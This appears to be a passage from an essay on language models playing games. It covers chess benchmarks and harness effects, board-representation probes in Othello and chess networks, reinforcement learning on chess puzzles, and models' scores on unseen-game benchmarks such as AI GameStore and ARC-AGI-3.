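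GPT-4o had a different weakness. It followed the instructions but couldn't checkmate an opponent that didn't try to defend itself, so its games lasted almost to the limit. The transformer trained on Stockfish's scores also had trouble finishing games, but only because it didn't choose consistently between the winning moves it found. GPT-4o probably never found most of its winning moves.

Models played better moves when they reasoned more. Kolasani and colleagues called a move a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The non-reasoning model GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, while the reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium. Having several copies of o4-mini propose moves brought no comparable benefit.

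Changes to the harness also had large effects. The next table shows two models' scores against the random player, again counting a draw as half a win.

| Harness | Grok 3 Mini, low effort | o4-mini, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Position in standard chess code | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, so the model only has to move | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
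| Record of earlier moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |

With only 30 games per setting, a difference of ten points could easily be luck. But o4-mini's gains of more than 20 points suggest much of its apparent weakness at chess came from working through the menu of actions. Grok 3 Mini, by contrast, seems to have needed the list of legal moves.

The researchers measured the models' strength against a competent opponent, Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill. Its lowest level corresponds to a rating of about 250 on Chess.com, and each further level adds 125 points. The best model they tested this way, o3 at low effort, reached only 758, slightly above the site's average. A player rated 758 should score about 3% against Dragon's tenth level.

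### Ratings in 2026

Newer models play much better. In April 2026, The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as the new leader of the LLM Chess ranking with a rating of 1511, ahead of GPT-5. If that rating is on the same scale as the 758 of o3 at low effort, Gemini would score about 99% against it. In a separate ranking, the AI Chess Leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the reasoning list with 1869 and Gemini 3 Pro led the continuation list with 1810 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*).

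The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* notes that ratings from different groups of players are not comparable, so the difference of more than 300 points between Gemini's ratings on the two leaderboards does not show that it improved. For the same reason, subtracting Gemini's rating from the specialised transformer's 2299 does not give an exact difference in strength. Still, a chess network with 270 million weights clearly plays far better than most language models, although they are vastly larger.

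Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind and the data-science company Kaggle launched in 2025, also ranks models, using games they play against one another. The organisers told Chessdom that in the first chess event the models received only text and had no tools, and that the software didn't check their moves for them. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition. A chess columnist for The Spectator called the play "woeful" but noted that most games at least ended in checkmate rather than in disqualification for illegal moves. The models often opened sensibly and made their serious errors later.

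*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led this ranking by February 2026, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says the models' written thoughts use familiar chess ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. These written thoughts are weaker evidence than the ratings, because a model can write a sensible explanation for a move it chose in some other way.

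Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models can handle positions absent from their training data. A program created 100 new positions, each with a single best move. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, no leading model solved 40% of them. Five experienced human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The best two solved 75%, while a player rated 1700 solved nine of 19 (47%). The puzzles in this sample were somewhat harder than the full set, at least for the models, but 19 puzzles are too few for a precise comparison between the models and a 1700 player.

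### Reading a board from inside a network

Ratings measure how well a model plays but not how it keeps track of the game. A player who hears only a list of moves has to work out where every piece stands, and researchers have examined whether small transformers do the same.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only to predict the next move in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs trapped between their own. The training data consisted of lists of moves, without the board or the rules, but the network almost always predicted a legal move.

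The researchers then trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict from the transformer's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong on fewer than 2% of squares, so the transformer had evidently computed most of the board from the moves.

A probe may find information that the network never uses. To check, the researchers altered the network's activity until the probe read a different board position. The network then predicted moves that were legal in that position, which shows that it was using this information.

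Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network stores the board in a simpler form than the first study suggested. Probes that only take a weighted sum of the network's activity had worked poorly when they looked for black and white discs, but they succeeded when they looked for "mine" and "theirs". The network switches sides with every move, so it makes sense for it to record the discs from the current player's point of view.

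Karvonen got a similar result in chess. He probed a network that had learned only from game records, and the probes identified the contents of about 99% of squares. The network played at the level of a reasonable amateur, and about 99.8% of its moves were legal.

If 99.8% of the network's moves are legal and its errors are independent, about 8% of games in which it makes 40 moves would contain at least one illegal move. A network can therefore track the board mostly accurately and still make illegal moves more often than any serious human player would.

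### Good predictions from an incoherent map

An accurate reading of individual squares doesn't guarantee that a network has learned how positions relate to one another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed two tests of whether a network has learned these relationships.

One test uses different sequences that lead to the same state. In chess, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. e4 produce the same position with Black to move, so a network with a coherent model should accept the same continuations after both. The other test uses sequences that lead to different states, and the network should distinguish continuations that are legal in one state but not in the other.

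A network can predict legal moves well and still fail both tests. Suppose two positions share 29 of their 30 legal moves. A network that confuses them will usually name a legal move anyway, so its mistake rarely shows up when researchers check only the next move.

In their clearest example, the researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi trips through Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave a legal next turn, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the answers implied, it contained streets that don't exist and couldn't fit into the real city. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers forced detours, since finding a new route requires an accurate map.

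They also tested Othello networks. One trained on randomly generated games did almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games did badly. Strong players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so their games omit much of what can happen on the board. Zhou and Riis's distinction between a champion and an expert depends on the same kind of gap in training data. The CoinRun agent's training had such a gap too, and the agent learned to run right because the coin never moved in its training levels.

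In the Othello study, the same transformer design produced a coherent model from one set of games and an incoherent one from another, so the architecture can't be the whole cause of the incoherence. The result also shows that high-quality games may be the wrong data for learning rules. A language model's chess data probably resembles the championship set, because people mostly publish games between competent players.

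### Gary Marcus and the illegal moves

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses chess to argue that language models lack reliable models of the world. In his 2025 essay *Generative AI's Crippling and Widespread Failure to Induce Robust Models of the World*, he points out that language models were trained on the rules of chess and vast numbers of games, and can reproduce the rules when asked. Yet they sometimes make illegal moves, such as jumping a queen over another piece. A person who knew the rules that well would not do this, so Marcus concludes that language models don't maintain a proper representation of the board.

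The board probes partly answer Marcus, since they show that a transformer can learn to represent the board without being told to. But his claim is about robust models, and the tests by Vafa and colleagues give it some support. An internal board that is right most of the time can still be wrong in an unusual position. The probed networks were also small and trained only on game records, and a large language model may track the board less well.

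The comparison with specialised chess programs is partly unfair to language models. AlphaZero and the transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues never make illegal moves because the surrounding software only lets them choose between legal ones, so their legal play doesn't show whether the networks know the rules. A language model that must write its own move has a harder task, closer to playing blindfold, and people playing blindfold occasionally make illegal moves.

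Newer models also weaken the factual premise. In the games against a random player, o3 never lost by breaking instructions, and o4-mini did well without a list of legal moves. Better reasoning removed many illegal moves, which suggests that they are not an unavoidable result of training on text. Written reasoning may well compensate for a poor internal representation of the board by reconstructing the position at every move, as a defender of Marcus could argue. In that case, the complete system still has a usable model of the game, even if a single pass through the network doesn't.

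Marcus's argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about reliability than as proof that language models represent nothing. If they represented nothing, their legal moves in new positions would be very hard to explain.

Discussions of this argument often mention a June 2025 game in which ChatGPT lost to *Video Chess*, a 1979 program for the Atari 2600. Robert Caruso, the engineer who arranged the game, said that ChatGPT confused pieces and repeatedly lost track of the board, even after he switched to standard notation. This was one person's session with one model, and it adds nothing to what the larger tests show.

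### Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles

If language models play chess badly because they have had too little practice, further training should help. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* by training three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, using 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position and the legal moves, and the model had to reason in writing before choosing a move.

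For every position, the model produced several answers. Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowered the probability of the others. This method, called GRPO, gives each answer i with reward rᵢ the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The researchers compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was the move's chance of winning, as estimated by the 270-million-weight transformer from Ruoss and colleagues.

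Suppose four answers contain moves with winning chances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and none is the best move. The dense reward gives them weights of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the model learns to prefer the last. The sparse reward is zero for all four, so the model learns nothing about which move was better. A weak model will often miss the best move in all its answers, which probably explains why the sparse reward failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama.

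The dense reward generally worked better, and it also worked better than training the models to copy the best move. But every model levelled off at solving about 25 to 30% of the puzzles, while the judge that supplied the rewards solves 95.4%. Hwang and colleagues then gave two of the models 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning about chess before the reinforcement learning. The models' explanations became more thorough, but Qwen2.5-7B solved no more puzzles and Llama solved fewer.

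The researchers attributed the limit to the models' lack of chess knowledge. They gave the original models a position followed by one to five moves and asked for the resulting position. Every model scored 0.0%. When asked to pick the better of two moves, the versions trained to follow instructions scored between 52.0 and 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the researchers' view, reinforcement learning strengthens abilities that a model has already gained in pretraining, and these models had gained too little chess ability for it to work on.

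That explanation is plausible, but the zero scores exaggerate the problem. The answer had to match a complete code for the position, so a single error made it wrong. Hwang and colleagues also used little training data. Ruoss and colleagues had about 800,000 scored moves for every position in it. The plateau appeared in a small model trained briefly on puzzles, and it may not apply to larger models or longer training.

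### A stronger player, but perhaps a narrower one

Training on far more chess does produce better players. Hwang and colleagues cite ChessLLM, a language model fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of complete games. It reached a rating of 1788 without search, about the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This supports the view that a lack of chess knowledge held the smaller models back.

Hwang and colleagues warn that the training behind this improvement can make a model overfit to chess notation and answer ordinary questions with fragments of it. A language model that has lost some of its ability to use language is close to being a larger, less efficient version of a specialised game-playing network.

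*ChessArena* (2025) describes more varied training for Qwen3-8B. The model learned first from conversations about chess rules and tactics, then from selected games between language models, and finally from reinforcement learning with GRPO. It improved substantially and approached the performance of much larger reasoning models. Starting with explanations seems sensible given the earlier plateau, because it supplies the background that rewards alone failed to teach. But the larger models were not strong players, so matching them was a modest goal.

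None of this training tests whether a fine-tuned language model would resist new attacks better than KataGo did. To find out, researchers would have to train an opponent specifically to beat the language model, or change the rules and measure how much of the improvement remains.

### From small games to mathematics

Other researchers use games to teach skills that might be useful elsewhere. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by self-play on simple two-player games, including Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck and one round of betting. Unlike AlphaZero, the model writes out its reasoning before each move, so the training can also change how it reasons.

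After training on Kuhn poker alone, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. It did better than a version fine-tuned on 25,000 games by expert players. The researchers suggest that poker encouraged habits that also help in mathematics, such as dividing a problem into cases and calculating expected values. A Qwen reasoning model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs gained only 2.0% on average, presumably because it already had many of these habits.

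By contrast, AlphaZero's chess training was of no use in another game. But it is uncertain how much the poker itself contributed to this transfer. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded an earlier Qwen model at random while it practised mathematics. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. The training had apparently brought out skills the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families.

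SPIRAL's gains could have a similar origin, though its model never practised mathematics during training. The comparison with expert games shows that self-play helped more than imitation, but it doesn't show that the model needed meaningful results to learn from. Testing a version that played the same games but had its wins and losses assigned at random would help separate the two explanations.

Lmgame-Bench (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tests models on six video games, including Tetris, *Super Mario Bros.* and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Its harness can describe the screen in text and keep a memory of earlier moves, so that poor vision doesn't hide a model's ability to plan. The paper reports that reinforcement learning on a single game improved a model's results on games it hadn't trained on and on planning tasks outside the benchmark.

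A language model trained on one game therefore doesn't always improve only at that game. The outcome seems to depend on what the training changes. Long training on chess records mainly adds knowledge of chess. Short training on simple games can strengthen ways of reasoning that other tasks also need, but it won't teach a model the thousands of patterns that a strong chess player knows.

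## Games that no model has seen before

Even a language model that plays chess badly has been trained on a great deal of writing about it, so a game it has never seen is a different test. In general video game playing, one program has to play many different games. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, called this the ideal testbed for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system as versatile as a person. Ten years later, he and his colleagues argue that nobody has built a general video game player.

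### What people bring to a new game

Togelius and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, planning and language models each fail at unfamiliar games for a different reason. They say people do better because well-designed games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense" (quoted in Popular Science). A person who opens a new game already expects ladders to be for climbing and unsupported objects to fall. A reinforcement-learning agent that starts with random weights has to learn this from the score.

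A skilled person might need tens of hours to learn a new game, and the researchers want a general player to learn one in about the same time. According to NYU Tandon, they expect this to require new architectures and new ways of learning.

According to Popular Science, a reinforcement-learning program may need four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while a person usually works out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours. The comparison is less damaging to the program than it sounds, because finishing a game normally takes longer than working out its mechanics. The program also played for only about four times as long as a person who took the full ten hours, although at 30 interactions per second it acted far more often than a person could.

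Programming is the exception in their account. Togelius calls it a "well-behaved game", one with clear rules and immediate feedback (Feedbagel, *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*). Language models can therefore write games that they play badly. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the first version of a browser shooting game from one prompt, in about eight hours and without human feedback.

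This account makes the limit look less permanent than Togelius and colleagues suggest. Many video games also have clear rules, a score and immediate feedback. If models are good at programming because developers trained them on so much of it, similar training on games might work too. But the proposed standard rules out earlier exposure, so this training would meet it only if the skill carried over to games the models had not trained on.

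### Pokémon with help

Language models have finished a few famous video games. AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* (2026), a summary of Togelius's views, says that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025. The model was much slower than a human player, repeated bizarre mistakes and relied on custom software. Without such software, performance drops sharply, according to NYU Tandon.

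The objection is that a harness of this kind does part of the playing. If software turns the screen into a labelled map and finds a route to the exit, the model doesn't have to interpret the screen or navigate. But a language model can't press buttons, so it always needs some harness. The objection can therefore only be about how much the harness does and whether somebody wrote it for that game.

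*Pokémon Blue* is also a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar games, because fans have been publishing walkthroughs for decades. So is *Pokémon FireRed*, which GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). These runs show that a model with enough support can keep playing a very long game, but they are little evidence of how it would handle a game that nobody has described.

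### A hundred games from the app stores

*AI GameStore* comes closest to the test that Togelius and colleagues propose, in which a system must play the most popular games on Steam and the App Store. The researchers started from 7,500 entries in Apple's charts, covering five categories in 15 countries, and 500 independent games on Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess which would work as short games with a numerical score, which left 100.

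Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from its description. A language model tested the code and fixed the bugs it found. One of the researchers then played the result and asked for changes, an average of 4.7 times per game. Each game took about half an hour to make. The researchers published ten of the games and kept the other 90 private.

The code is therefore new to every model, but the ideas in it aren't. People who compared the new versions with their originals rated the similarity of the mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, against 16.8 for unrelated games. A model that has read about the original game could use that knowledge, and so could a person who has played it.

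The human baseline comes from 106 people, who each played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes each, without practice. Seven models played every game three times. The models react too slowly for real-time play, so the harness paused the game after each second and prompted the model for the next second's actions, in five steps of 0.2 seconds. The prompt contained a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and notes the model had written to itself.

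The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. The researchers set the median human score on each game to 100, counted anything below 1 as 1, and took the geometric mean across the games. Complete failures lower this average sharply. If a model scored 1 on a third of the games and 25 on the rest, its geometric mean would be 8.5 and its ordinary mean 17. The real results were roughly similar. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and usually reached 10 to 30% of the human score on the others, though they beat the median person on a few easy games.

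The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games that need little coordination, so slow reactions do not seem to be the main cause. They did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. Performance also fell as games combined more of the seven abilities that the researchers rated. The human scores already reflect any difficulty people have with games that need several skills at once.

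The models also took 12 to 18 times as long as people. That is a practical weakness for anything that has to act in real time, but it doesn't explain the low scores, because the game was paused while the models worked out their moves and the extra time should have helped.

### Games written on demand

Other researchers keep games out of the training data by making new ones easy to produce. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition framework, released in 2014, in which programs play games they have not seen before. Each game is a short text in the Video Game Description Language that defines the objects, what happens when they meet and how the game ends. Only some tracks give the program a simulation of the game in which it can try out moves in advance.

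*GVGAI-LLM*, which Togelius also worked on, updates the older benchmark to test language models on arcade-style games from this framework. Researchers can write new games when the existing ones become too familiar. NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes Togelius on how the models did: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." The benchmark dates from August 2025, so his verdict applies better to models of that period than to those of late 2026.

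New games written in one description language also resemble one another, because they reuse the same kinds of objects and collisions. A model trained on many of them could become good at new games in that language without becoming good at games in general, much as agents trained on thousands of Procgen levels handled new levels from the same generator.

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces gg-bench, a benchmark built from newly generated games. Language models play against agents that learned the games by reinforcement learning, so the benchmark compares them with trained programs instead of people. Most of the models' failures were ordinary defeats, and only a small share were draws or errors by the language model, such as invalid moves.

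In the game Cross Over, two players move pieces one or two steps at a time along a track and try to invade the other's territory or capture all the other's pieces. In one game that the reasoning model o1 lost, it moved a piece to a square where the agent could take it. o1 then took a piece in return, but this left its back line undefended, and the agent invaded its territory. Another of o1's pieces stayed on its starting square for the whole game.

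This looks like the Connect Four games that the frontier models lost to a simple tree search, where the model also followed the rules but overlooked what its opponent could do next. But the agent had practised Cross Over extensively and o1 had not, and a human beginner would often lose to a practised opponent too. gg-bench has no scores from people who had only read the rules, so it can't show that the models fail where a beginner would succeed.

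### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 supplies the missing human scores and makes the game harder to recognise. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on abstract reasoning, released it in March 2026. It consists of 135 environments, each a small turn-based puzzle game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize gives every model the same system prompt, which contains no instructions for the games or hints about their goals. A player has to try actions, see what changes, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win.

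The designers also avoid anything that requires knowledge of a language or a particular culture. The games rely only on what the designers call core knowledge, such as the idea that the world contains objects. People solved all 135 environments without instructions or earlier experience of them.

Only 25 of the games are public. The main results come from a semi-private set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. This set is not completely secret, because the models run on companies' servers, which receive the games during a test.

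The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, it is

(human actions / model's actions)², with a maximum of 1

Because the ratio of human to model actions is squared, a model that takes 20 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The squaring is meant to keep models from scoring well by trying everything. Only actions that change the game count, so longer reasoning doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight because they require a better understanding of the game.

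The baseline for each environment is the second-best result among ten people playing it for the first time, so it is higher than typical human performance. A person who needed one and a half times as many actions as the baseline would score 44%. ARC Prize's claim that people solve 100% of the environments means that people can finish them. A model's score of 30% does not mean that it has 30% of an average person's ability.

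### Six months of scores

The table shows the official scores of successive models, which The Decoder and Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, report.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

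The best score at the release in March was Gemini's 0.37%, so the record rose more than a hundredfold in about six months. The squared formula makes the improvement in play look larger than it was. For example, a model that already finishes a level raises its score from 1% to 25% by cutting its actions from ten times the baseline to twice the baseline.

But greater efficiency can't be the whole explanation, because the newer models also finished games that earlier ones could not. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 beat five public games that no earlier model had beaten. Even so, models had beaten only six of the 25 public games by then.

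Greg Kamradt reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It also scored 99.9% with a different harness. The news site EconoTimes was still reporting both figures on 28 October 2026. Luo and colleagues mention that ARC Prize has also evaluated Claude Fable 5.2.

### Two harnesses and one model

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model save notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the tester can't read. It also uses compaction, which shortens a long history by summarising it instead of cutting off the oldest part. The table shows Astra's scores and the total cost of each test.

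| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

More reasoning per move made the tests cheaper because the model finished the games in fewer moves. It raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. A likely reason is that the Standard harness doesn't keep the model's earlier reasoning, so the model has to spend part of each turn working out again what it already knew.

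OpenAI had found the same weakness in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model scored 38.3% instead of 7.8%. This is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's own article refers to tripled scores in its title, so the two figures may not come from exactly comparable tests. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings switched on.

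François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that he rejects harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge about its format. He does accept general settings that the provider didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use, as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

Other results support this distinction. With a harness written at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who had studied the first game supplied whatever made the difference there. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a more extreme case, a harness that ARC Prize itself built with as much human intelligence as it could, which scored 95.3% on the public games. Togelius and colleagues' objection is correct for harnesses like these.

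That objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which contains nothing about any game. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after every action gives it a handicap that no human player has. Astra's 99.9% is therefore the fairer figure for comparing it with people, while its 62.7% on the Standard harness is fairer for comparing it with other companies' models, because that harness treats them all alike.

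Memory alone is not enough, though, because remembering a theory of a game helps a model only if the theory is good. In May, ARC Prize tested a harness based on the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. The harness had memory and a tool for running code, but it scored only 5.2% on the public games.

The same handicap may have lowered the scores in AI GameStore, where the models kept written notes but the prompt did not include their earlier reasoning. They did especially badly on games that require memory, but it is unclear how much the harness contributed without repeating the test with the earlier reasoning included.

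### Turning a game into a program

Kamradt observed that Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan its actions. Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated tasks into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

AlphaZero-style programs can't write down a rule, which kept them from mastering Nim. Astra forms an explicit theory after a few moves and can drop it if the next move contradicts it. The language models that played Nim perfectly might have remembered Bouton's solution, but nobody had published the rules of ARC Prize's private games. Models that solve these games must find at least some rules for themselves. Those rules are probably much simpler than the nim-sum, since ordinary people discover them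 within one session.

Other systems write the theory down as a program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues have a language model write a simulator of a game, and a tree search then uses the simulator to choose moves. This addresses two of the obstacles that Togelius and colleagues describe. The language model supplies the simulator that planning needs, and the search looks ahead, which the language model does badly. The approach also turns an unfamiliar game into a programming task, which language models are good at.

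A correct simulator prevents the kind of mistake that Gemini 2.5 Pro made when it worked out positions by hand, such as losing track of a piece after several moves. But if the simulator has an error, it applies that error every time, and the search may then plan a win that the real game doesn't allow. The KataGo adversary won by finding positions that a value network misjudged, and a search will find a simulator's flaws in much the same way if they seem to lead to a win.

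The approach can also reintroduce the weaknesses of game-playing programs. Rada and Lisý's tree search had a perfect simulator of Nim and still lost every game to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model that wrote a simulator of Nim and left every decision to such a search could play worse than one that calculated the nim-sum itself. To avoid this, the model would also have to write the nim-sum calculation into its program.

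*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that writes this kind of knowledge as code. It develops a general search procedure in C++ and separate pieces of code for each game, which a language model derives from the rules. Some of these pieces suggest promising actions and some estimate the value of a position, which AlphaZero's policy and value networks learned to do through self-play. For games with hidden information, others guess what has happened out of the player's sight.

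ARC-AGI-3 doesn't supply the rules of its games, which makes all of this harder, but two entries show that it can still work. DreamTeam, on the community leaderboard, has six agents that build a program of each game while they play and revise it as they learn more. It scored 38.1% on the public games in May, at a cost of $18,000. A small open-source language model from Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's open competition. It plays by writing Python that converts the state of the game into variables, running code, taking an action and checking the result (ARC Prize, 2026).

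### Did the companies train for the test?

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which helps a model explore and plan in games it doesn't know. The Decoder suggests that the lead may instead come from training on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have paid people to label useful actions and failed attempts in such puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to reward exploring, discovering rules and correcting mistakes. The company has not explained the gain, and there is no evidence that it trained the model on the private games.

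Another benchmark, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games called Witness, gives the suspicion some support. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

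Ning says this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although his test can't identify what Anthropic used. The model stated the rules before its first move, which is a sign that it recognised the type of puzzle, since it had no experience of that particular one to reason from. But the two benchmarks are scored differently, and ARC-AGI-3's squared formula would turn the same improvement into a larger number. The worse result on the unusual game is harder to dismiss, but it comes from only one game.

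Targeted training can't account for everything. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each had the same weights with and without retained reasoning, yet Astra's scores with the two harnesses differ by more than 35 points. Whatever their training contained, lost memory caused a large part of the remaining failure in the official tests. But a model can only benefit from memory if it has learned how to investigate a game, and practice on similar puzzles would be an obvious way to learn that.

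If the companies did train on similar puzzles, the result would still be meaningful. An agent that learns from 16,000 CoinRun levels and then solves new ones has learned more than the levels it saw. A model that practises on thousands of puzzle games and then solves Chollet's private ones has also generalized, but at a higher level, because each of these games has its own rules. However, the Witness results suggest that in July the skill did not extend very far beyond puzzles of this type.

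### Which reply the rise supports

The rise is poor evidence that scale removes the limits. If scale did, scores should improve steadily within a family of models that differ only in size. The models in the table differ in training, reasoning and much else, and their developers have not published their sizes. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained about 30 points with no change in size.

It fits better with the reply that varied training produces robust players. A language model brings knowledge of many games, puzzles and programs to each new environment, and it uses the same weights in every environment. Luo and colleagues distinguish this from reusing an algorithm, as with DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with one training configuration but needed a separate model for each. AlphaZero is another example of reusing an algorithm. Only a system that keeps its weights when the game changes can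 show that what it learned in one game helps in another.

If The Decoder is right about targeted training, that lends some support to the reply that fine-tuning removes a failure. But the support would be weak, as it was with KataGo's defences. KataGo soon beat the rings it had trained against but kept losing to new ones. Nobody has yet trained an adversary to design puzzle games that Astra fails, so Astra's 99.9% measures performance on games that people designed to be fair.

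The models also improved when they could reason for longer and keep their reasoning from one move to the next, a change that does not belong to any of the three replies. Self-play programs like KataGo have a fixed search and no written thoughts to keep. At least for games of this kind, this is strong evidence against the premise that the additional features of language models make no difference.

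Togelius and colleagues wrote that a language model faced with an unseen game is almost certain to fail. That was true of ARC-AGI-3 in March but no longer true by September. Their larger claim is still open, because ARC Prize's games are small, turn-based and short, while bestsellers on Steam can require quick reactions and dozens of hours of play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the benchmark's games, like real tasks, require a player to handle novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt. A player of a 40-hour game must also remember in the last hour what it learned in the first.

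AI GameStore's 90 private games would be a good next test for Astra. They have a human baseline and come from many genres, and no company could have studied them in advance as closely as the format of ARC-AGI-3. If Astra reached the human median with retained reasoning, training for one type of puzzle would be an unlikely explanation for its September result. If it stayed near 10%, that result would look much more like mastery of a single genre.
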